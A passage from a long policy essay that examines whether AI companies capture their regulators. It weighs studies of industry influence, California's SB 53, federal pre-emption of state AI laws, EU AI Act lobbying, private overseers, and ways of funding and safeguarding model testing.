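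In the 2014 book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a regulator who wants only to serve the public but cannot predict what a rule will do without the industry's help. Following the industry's advice may be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. This result depends on companies fully understanding the social costs of what they do. Wallach doubts that they do, and if he is right, a regulator who defers to an industry may get confident advice from people who don't understand those costs either.

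Agencies that regulate only one industry also seem more vulnerable to capture. Posner wrote in 1969 that such commissions face strong pressure because they are "intimately involved in the affairs of a particular industry" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). The Environmental Protection Agency deals with many industries, whose interests often conflict. In his chapter of the 2014 book, Posner argues that multi-industry agencies have changed the debate so much that it might be clearer to stop using the word "capture". Carpenter and Moss keep the word because their definition includes corrosive capture, which can still occur in agencies that regulate many industries.

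Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that splitting oversight of one industry among several regulators could have a similar effect, since a company would have to win over all of them. But Moss and Carpenter point out that this argument assumes the officials know enough to be worth corrupting. If they know too little, dividing a small number of experts among several agencies would make each agency more dependent on the industry.

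That makes an agency's own expertise especially important. Cuéllar compared three public health agencies, including the FDA, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies, which had built up their own scientific staff and a reputation for competence, were much more independent of the industries they regulated. But their reputation may be partly a result of their independence, so the comparison doesn't show how much a weak agency would gain by hiring scientists.

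Outside experts, the obvious alternative, may have the same problem. Luigi Zingales argues in the 2014 book that business has captured many academic economists, who need companies' data and may want seats on their boards. Wallach thinks Zingales stretches the word "capture" too far, since he would apply it even to an economist who considers political limits when giving advice. The worry about data is harder to dismiss, because if only the companies have the information, an independent professor has to ask them for it too.

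## Evidence of capture in AI policy

Since 2024, researchers have looked for industry influence on AI policy in expert interviews, news reports and public comments to federal agencies. They mostly found companies trying to weaken or avoid rules, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers accelerationists describe. But finding an attempt at influence is much easier than showing that it changed a policy for the worse.

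### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these studies. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition covers both weak and strict rules but, unlike Carpenter and Moss's, does not require intent.

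The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it mattered. One thought AI developers were not yet seeking a competitive advantage through regulation because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

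The first reason is out of date, given Anthropic's current revenue. The second still applies to anyone trying to catch up with the frontier labs, but not to a start-up training a much cheaper model.

Wei and colleagues also counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
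| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model works |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling a committee that sets standards |
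| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |
| Private threats | 0 | Threatening to sue a regulator |

One expert gave Andreessen Horowitz as an example of donations. The firm had announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Wei and colleagues also cite Andreessen's essay among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

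The counts measure how many experts recognised a channel, but not how much it changed policy. The interviewers showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the list may have influenced the answers. The interviews also took place before California had passed either of its frontier AI bills, so the experts were predicting what companies would do when a binding law was close.

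A former congressional staffer gave the explanation closest to the accelerationist one, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does because it can then avoid new spending while its competitors have to catch up. This explanation fits a lab that supports disclosure rules after publishing its own safety framework. Such a law could still help the public if the lab's existing practice is good.

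### What 100 news articles contain

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common involved influencing public debate or getting around existing law, for example by ignoring privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. Companies and officials mostly justified this conduct by arguing for less regulation, on the grounds that rules stifle innovation, create red tape or weaken a country's competitiveness.

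Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers chose because it was about capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The revolving door, in which officials take industry jobs and industry staff take government jobs, appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The two groups therefore give very different estimates of how common these practices are.

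It was also hard to decide what counted. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but another pair of readers might have produced a different total.

Many of the 249 instances would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks a copyright law has not changed the law, and it has not captured a regulator unless it also persuades officials not to enforce the law. An official who talks about competitiveness may have adopted the industry's view or may have held it already. Kwak had the same difficulty separating cultural capture from ideology.

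Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Investigators can use their list of mechanisms to decide what to look for, but the claim that capture is an emergency needs other evidence.

### Who supplies the evidence

Companies might gain influence by giving officials more technical information than anyone else can. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal dockets, which are the files an agency opens when it proposes a rule or asks for information. They started with 13,698 comments, removed short ones, duplicates and unreadable files, and analysed the remaining 2,664.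 They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

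The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health comments. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and charities as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

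Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This conclusion is fair for citations but less convincing for information in general, because a lab's most valuable knowledge may be unpublished test results that nobody can cite. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that companies attached to their comments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its technical material.

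A company can also avoid the comment process by meeting officials in private. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments had any effect, since many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. This is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that agencies cited a company more often when a charity it funded had also commented. The agency may have cited the company only to reject its argument and reduce the risk of losing in court.

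### Two reasons to distrust safety talk

Others besides accelerationists suspect that companies use the language of safety for their own ends. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

The two suspicions lead to opposite predictions. If Andreessen is right, a lab that publishes a safety framework would next ask the government to require something similar, preferably at a cost its competitors cannot afford. If Yew and Judge are right, the lab would present the framework as a reason no law is needed.

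There is some evidence for both Yew and Judge's argument and Andreessen's. The voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House in September 2026 fits Yew and Judge's argument, as does OpenAI's attempt to have other agreements count as compliance with SB 53. Anthropic's call for binding tests fits their argument badly and Andreessen's better, although he would not have predicted Anthropic's support for exempting small companies.

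SB 53 falls between the two predictions because it requires large developers to have a safety framework but lets each write its own. A company might also fit both predictions at different times, first using voluntary standards to delay a law and then, once a law looks inevitable, asking legislators to copy those standards. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to record what a lab said about each bill while the bill could still pass, and whether the lab wanted it stricter or weaker.

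### The campaign to override state laws

The best candidate for corrosive capture in American AI policy is federal pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. Some of the industry's largest political donors support a single set of light national rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that, according to the legal research group LawAI, would have overridden all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

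That attempt failed, and by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The same month, President Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps:

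- On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

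The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the laws he had warned them against.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have pre-empted some state laws for three years, possibly including all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal measures in return, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as duties on transparency and incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and a system of independent verification.

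A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the bipartisan AI draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's pre-emption clause.

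The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general laws or rules for users of AI. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

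By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. This is close to what Amodei wants. Democrats will have a House majority from January, so a bill that overrides stricter state laws now looks less likely to pass.

### The case for one national law

Pre-emption can serve the public as well as the industry. Frontier models are sold in every state, and their most serious risks cross state borders. Differences between state laws also raise companies' costs without making anyone safer. Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

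The strength of this defence depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose four states have frontier AI laws that together prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost developers $60 million a year, and half of that cost comes from differences between the laws.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four state laws | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
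| One slightly weaker federal law | $90 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Pre-emption with no replacement | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In this example, the public gains $20 million a year from the weaker federal law and loses $40 million from pre-emption with no replacement. The industry saves money in both cases, so a legislator cannot tell from its support for pre-emption which of the two is on offer. A federal law would also have to keep up with the technology, because states could no longer experiment with better rules while Congress was deadlocked. LawAI opposed the June draft as written but thought that a bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

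### Weaker rules in Europe

The European Union is a different test because it had already passed a comprehensive AI law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies tried to weaken the AI Act during negotiations by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones. Another said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

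Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved with the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. His lobbying resembles corrosive capture, but Mistral was much smaller than the American labs it was challenging, so an exemption might have made the market more competitive while also making AI less safe.

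Industry pressure continued after the AI Act passed. Birhane and colleagues say that the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. They also cite an argument that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped draft, became weaker at every stage until its human rights protections were optional.

A defender of these changes could say that officials often discover that a complicated law is unworkable only when companies prepare to comply with it, and that it is better to correct the law early than to enforce a mistake. Companies are also the most likely to notice such problems. European privacy and discrimination law still protects human rights, so a shorter code might let a small team of regulators concentrate on catastrophic risks. This defence is stronger for removing duplicated paperwork than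 for removing a protection that no other law provides. To establish capture, a critic would have to examine each change separately, since some may have removed waste and others safeguards.

The industry did not get everything it wanted, since the AI Act's exemption for openly licensed models still excludes the most powerful ones.

### Applying the three tests

Carpenter and Moss test for capture by asking what the public interest is, whether policy has shifted away from it, and what part the industry played in that shift. SB 53 faces two charges, that it keeps out newcomers and that companies weakened it before it passed.

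| Charge | Public interest | Shift in policy | Industry's intent and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 keeps out newcomers | Met | Fails on present evidence | Fails on present evidence |
| Companies weakened SB 53 | Met | Toward industry, but harm to the public unproven | Lacks evidence |
| Federal pre-emption serves industry | Met | Fails for legislation; partly met by executive action | Intent and action met; effect lacks evidence |

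For SB 53, a critic can meet the first test by saying that the public wants disclosure that makes dangerous mistakes rarer without deterring good new developers. Incident reports and the number of new developers could confirm or refute this. The critic should settle on this account before looking at the results, because Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and almost any law will fail at least one of them.

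The charge that SB 53 keeps out newcomers fails the second test for now. The law exempts companies with lower revenue from its main duties, and legislators widened that exemption while revising the bill, which would have weakened any barrier the large labs wanted. The charge also fails the third test, because nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's record on the bill suggests that they wanted it to burden smaller companies. These conclusions could change if the state lowered the revenue threshold at a lab's request, or if customers began to demand full compliance from exempt suppliers.

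The charge that companies weakened the bill is stronger. The final version dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty, and both changes reduced the demands on large developers. The penalty cut probably matters less than it seems to, because at the revenue Kahn expects, Anthropic would earn the final maximum of $1 million in about eight minutes and the original $10 million in under an hour and a half. Losing the audits could matter much more, because outsiders might have found problems that a company missed or hid. But nobody knows how good those audits would have been, so the harm to the public remains unproven.

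The third test requires evidence that legislators made these changes because companies asked. Such evidence could come from letters, successive drafts or testimony from the people who negotiated the bill. An obvious rival explanation is that legislators wanted the signature of the governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. That would not entirely rule out industry influence, since the largest companies had also opposed the earlier bill. Even if a critic proved the whole charge, the capture would be weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense as long as the remaining disclosure was worth more than it cost.

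On pre-emption, a critic could say that state laws should stand until a federal law protects people at least as well for what it costs. This position meets the first test because it allows that a particular federal bill could be better than the laws it replaces.

The 2025 moratorium offered so little in place of the state laws that it would have had a good chance of meeting the second test, but Congress did not pass it, so it was at most an attempt at capture. The FRONTIER Act is not law either, and Trahan's version has been moving away from what opponents of state regulation wanted. Trump's order did change federal policy in companies' favour, but it did not repeal any state's law.

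Colorado comes closest to a completed policy shift. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Whether the public is worse off depends on how well the old requirements would have worked and what they would have cost.

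The third test concerns intent and action, which are easier to show for pre-emption than for SB 53. Investors and executives have openly funded a campaign for national rules that override state ones, and xAI went to court. They wanted the policy to change, which is enough on the looser reading of Carpenter and Moss's definition, even if they thought the change would help everyone. Anthropic wants states to remain free to go further, but capture does not require every company to take part.

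It is harder to show that the companies caused the changes that occurred. Colorado's legislators may have been responding to xAI, the Justice Department, or their own doubts about the law. Trump may have signed his order because industry donors and advisers persuaded him, or because he already disliked regulation. Drafts of the order and records of who met the officials writing it would help distinguish these explanations.

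## Whether the risk of capture is a reason not to regulate

People who found regulatory capture used to recommend deregulation, and many thought nothing else would work. Moss and Carpenter compare this to a cardiologist who knows no way to prevent heart failure "short of killing the patient". They think abolishing a rule makes sense only when capture is strong, meaning that the public would be better off with no rule. Even then, a government can replace what it abolishes, as France did with its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

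Most of the AI rules that accelerationists oppose do not exist yet, so legislators have to guess whether companies will capture them.

### Comparing a rule with its alternatives

Suppose a testing rule would be worth $40 million a year to the public if it worked as intended, but would cost the public $20 million a year if the labs captured it. Having no rule is worth zero. If p is the chance of capture, the rule's expected value in millions of dollars a year is

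40(1 − p) − 20p = 40 − 60p

The rule's expected value is positive whenever p, the chance of capture, is below two-thirds. A legislator who thought that chance was 60% should still vote for the rule, though it would be worth only $4 million a year on average.

Accelerationists reasonably reply that captured rules may be harder to get rid of, because firms and campaigners both defend them, as Yandle observed. If the rule lasted ten years when it worked and twenty when captured, the possible gain and the possible loss would both be $400 million, so the legislator should vote no if the chance of capture is 60%. They could instead write the rule to expire after ten years, which would restore the original balance of gain and loss but risk losing a good rule at renewal.

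The legislator should also consider better versions of the rule, not just the original rule or no rule. If a safeguard cost $5 million a year and halved the chance of capture to 30%, the ten-year rule would be worth $17 million a year instead of $4 million.

Without a new rule, courts could still apply general law on injury, contracts and fraud, as Dickinson recommends, so a new rule is worth only what it adds to that protection. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare relying on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

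General law works best when the company can pay for the harm. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the lab a tenth of the incentive to be careful that it should have.

A rule that companies have weakened can also be worse than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. They find that a badly designed minimum standard can reduce overall safety because the original developer leaves safety work to the specialist.

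Suppose that without a rule, the developer would do six units of safety work and the specialist one, for a total of seven. If a rule requires the specialist's finished product to reach five, the developer can stop at two and leave the other three to the specialist, so the total falls to five. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the 2025 preprint that presents the model, found that suitable standards for both companies do better than no regulation. The possibility of a harmful rule is therefore a reason to be careful about whom the rule covers, and to be especially suspicious of lobbyists who want the developer left out.

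### Lobbying for no rule

Leaving AI unregulated is also what some companies want. Leading the Future campaigns for light national rules that would override state laws, and some companies have asked legislators to wait. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* collects examples of companies making technical arguments for lighter or later regulation. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had told the American government to focus on helping that science mature. Google argued that using privacy-protecting technology would make it hard to comply with parts of the EU's draft AI Act, including a duty to give regulators access to data.

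These arguments may all have been correct. But anyone who distrusts a rule because a company supports it should also distrust a decision not to adopt a rule that a company opposes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. If that continues, people who fear capture should worry about missing or weak AI rules at least as much as about excessive ones.

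A company can also want some rules but less law overall. Law professor Zephyr Teachout writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, an end to state laws and immunity from laws against collusion. In AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*, Amba Kak, who helps run the institute, says that public fear has made it untenable for the companies to oppose all regulation. She thinks they have chosen the next best thing, putting themselves "in the driver's seat".

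### Private overseers

The R Street Institute wants insurers, standards bodies and competing private rule-makers to govern AI. It argues that developers and users know more about particular models than legislators do, and that public regulation crowds out private alternatives before they can grow. It expects that a private overseer that approved unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers, and that competition among overseers would reduce the risk of capture.

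*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator. Gillian Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whom Sacks later attacked.

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science and technology office, builds on their idea but makes it voluntary. Under his plan, the government would license several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, and a lab could opt into oversight by one of them. If that body certified that the lab took more care than the law normally requires, people could not sue the lab over its customers' misuse of its models. For instance, victims of a fraud committed with a certified lab's model could sue the fraudster but not the lab.

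Ball's main objection to a single government regulator is that groups other than AI companies would also try to influence it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and could press the regulator to require that a licensed professional check any AI work that competed with theirs. This would be much like the railroads' campaign against trucks. The objection is a good argument against giving one agency power over every use of AI, but an agency that could test only for biological and cyber risks could do little to protect lawyers from competition.

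Labs could capture private overseers too, especially if the labs choose and pay them. If certificates from a strict overseer and a lenient one give the same protection from lawsuits, labs have a reason to pick the lenient overseer. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. R Street nevertheless cites these agencies as a private system that works.

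*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of Hadfield and Clark's idea, acknowledges that the reward for being first to market might outweigh any incentive a government could offer private regulators. It suggests that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators it might work with, though it does not claim that this solves the problem. That difficulty would help if the company needed approval from most of them, but a company that can choose its own regulator needs to win over only one.

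Ball's plan includes protections against such a race to the bottom, and the government would supervise the overseers. But officials would have to recognise a bad overseer, which takes money and up-to-date technology, and Ball doubts that the government would provide enough of either. The labs could also lobby those officials to let a lenient overseer keep its licence.

The protection from lawsuits could also become a barrier to entry. A start-up that couldn't afford certification would remain open to claims that its certified competitors no longer faced, and business customers might prefer those competitors as safer suppliers. Companies would therefore be under some pressure to join the scheme, even though it would be legally voluntary.

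Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they pay when something goes wrong. They may be good overseers of risks such as fraud or faulty medical advice. They are less suited to catastrophes, because an insurer that could pay only part of a trillion-dollar claim has no more reason than the lab to worry about the rest.

Private bodies may be most useful for sharing information. Ball points out that labs could save effort by pooling safety research but risk breaking antitrust law if they talk directly. A neutral intermediary could pass on test results without release dates or prices, which would address some of the reasons for an antitrust exemption. His example is the Frontier Model Forum, but the labs themselves founded it, so competitors outside it may not see it as neutral.

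### Building safeguards into a public rule

Advocates of regulation recognised the danger of capture early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, warned that regulators who depended on companies' expertise might come to favour those companies, and called for institutions that could "limit and challenge the influence of private interests". Carpenter and Moss's book discusses several such institutions.

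| Safeguard | How it blocks influence | Possible version for AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | A company has to win over several bodies | Federal testing, with states free to go further | Each body may have too few experts |
| Notice and comment | Outsiders see a draft rule and can object | Publishing proposed safety tests | Private meetings before the draft |
| Court review | Judges can reject a rule that lacks evidence | Challenges to a test that ignores a known danger | Harm done before anyone sues |
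| Independent experts | Officials can check what companies tell them | An academic board with access to models | Experts who hope to work for a lab |
| Consumer representatives | Someone speaks for people with small stakes | A publicly funded office for people affected by AI | Disagreement about what the public wants |
| Appointed internal critics | A colleague has to argue the opposite case | An official who challenges each approval or new duty | Managers who ignore the critic |

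Scholars disagree about why notice and comment works. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress imposed such procedures to keep control of agencies and stop officials from selling out to an outside group. Steven Croley argued in 2008 that the procedures make agencies more independent of Congress. He reasoned that companies and legislators can watch an agency closely anyway, so requiring it to publish its plans mostly helps journalists and public-interest groups. Croley's account suggests that AI safety tests should go through notice and comment even when they are too technical for most of the public, because a few academics and small developers could still spot a test that suited only one lab.

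The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill values court review partly because American federal judges serve for life and need nothing from the industry. But a court can't act until a rule exists and someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A lab that must pay for a test can easily show that the rule affects it, whereas a citizen may struggle to show that a weak test has harmed them. Courts may therefore catch excessive AI rules more often than inadequate ones.

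Consumer representation might be hard to arrange for AI. Daniel Schwarcz finds that it works best when the representatives agree on their purpose and have expertise and legitimacy. AI safety advocates range from supporters of disclosure laws to people who want a complete halt, and a representative chosen from one group would not speak for the other. Gunnar Trumbull is more hopeful about scattered interests in general. His case studies suggest that consumers organise more easily than Stigler's theory implies and have influence because people see their claims as legitimate.

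Internal critics are a remedy for cultural capture, which the other safeguards may miss because the captured officials are sincere. Kwak proposes that agencies appoint "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. At an AI agency, the critic might argue in one case that a popular lab's model is too dangerous to approve, and in another that a new test would burden start-ups without making anyone safer.

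Most of these safeguards apply to an agency's actions, but corrosive capture often takes the form of inaction. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs already reviews major rules by comparing their costs and benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think it is hard for one industry to capture the office because it deals with all industries, and they want it to examine failures to act too. They also want agencies to review old rules regularly, so that a company would have to win again at each review. But the office might be slow to object to inaction under a president who calls AI's dangers a hoax.

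Wei and colleagues base their recommendations for AI on their interviews about industry influence. They recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that fewer people depend on the labs' accounts of their own systems. They also recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society. Independent funding would reduce the pressure on academics who need a lab's grant, but they may still need access to the lab's models. Money from Anthropic's shareholders would not count as independent for this purpose, even if it came through a foundation.

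### Who should pay for testing

Suppose a law requires outside tests of every new frontier model, at $4 million a model. If developers pay, a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends a fifth of it on one test, while a large lab spends a tiny share of its revenue. If developers also choose the tester, a strict tester may lose clients.

If public funds pay for the testing and a government agency assigns the testers, start-ups face no fee that could keep them out of the market, and a tester's income no longer depends on pleasing the lab.

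But labs could now weaken the rule by lobbying for a smaller budget. Testing 25 models a year would cost $100 million. If Congress provided $50 million, the agency would have to do shallower tests, skip some models or make developers wait. Few voters would notice the cut, whereas a vote to repeal the law would make headlines. A queue would also bring back the barrier to entry, since a start-up with nothing else to sell would be hurt most by the wait. Underfunding is a realistic worry even if no one lobbies for it. Ball notes that Congress has failed to properly fund the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties support the controls.

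A levy on large developers would protect the agency's budget from annual votes. At 0.1% of revenue, developers with combined revenue of $150 billion would pay $150 million a year, and start-ups below a revenue threshold would pay nothing. But the agency's income would then depend on the developers' sales, which could make officials reluctant to delay a profitable model. Carpenter has a similar concern about the fees drug companies pay the FDA. A reserve large enough to cover several years of testing would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

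The levy could apply to companies or to models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules in general should cover large developers rather than particular models. Ball shares Sacks's worry that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover much smaller firms. A threshold based on company size avoids this, but a regulator that deals with only five or six companies may become too close to them.

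No way of paying for tests ensures that they are good. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that the British and American AI safety institutes, which are public bodies, developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI or adopted standards the companies had set. Even with secure budgets, public testers could still rely on the labs to tell them which dangers to look for, and so overlook others. To prevent that, the agency would need its own researchers, whose careers did not depend on getting a job at a lab later.

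### Critics who think the safeguards fall short

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is less confident that safeguards will work. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold much of the power. He reviews several proposed remedies and finds them inadequate. But he presents this as a case for caution, and acknowledges that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules.

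Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations "to unjustly enrich themselves". On his account, captured safety rules would entrench the leading companies and create unfair barriers that hurt small developers and the public. A comparison of total costs and benefits leaves out this unfairness. Suppose a rule is worth $40 million a year to society after all its costs, but one unnecessary clause shifts $10 million a year from small developers to large labs. The public should still prefer the rule to no rule, but the small developers have a legitimate complaint.

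Removing the clause would end that injustice without the $40 million a year that abolishing the rule would cost. The unfairness is therefore usually a reason to change the rule. It becomes a reason to repeal the rule if the labs are powerful enough to block every change, or if the clause is one of many and nobody can find them all. Having no rule can also be unjust, since people who never agreed to a risk may suffer the harm while the labs keep the profit.

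Other critics worry more about rules that are too weak. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* claims in its full title that weak regulation is as bad as none. This is too strong as a general claim, because even a mild disclosure law can reveal useful information. It is more convincing when a weak federal law would override stronger state laws or let Congress say it had dealt with the problem.

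*AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "explicitly anti-capitalist approach", with democratic control of the infrastructure that AI depends on. This would reduce the influence of private shareholders, but a government that ran the data centres would also have reasons to regulate itself leniently.

Critics of the companies also disagree about who should regulate them. Teachout lists an AI-only regulator among the industry's demands, whereas Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency. They stress that AI depends on cloud computing, data brokers, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated. An agency responsible for all these markets would hear from companies with conflicting interests, which might make it harder to capture than one that dealt only with AI labs. But a few large companies operate in several of these markets, so interests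 across them may conflict less than those of the industries the Environmental Protection Agency oversees.

AI Now wants the public to lead in writing the rules. Its proposals include bans on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on the data companies may collect, and tougher antitrust enforcement. The bans might be the hardest to change quietly, because a journalist can notice a new exception to a ban more easily than a small change to a technical test.
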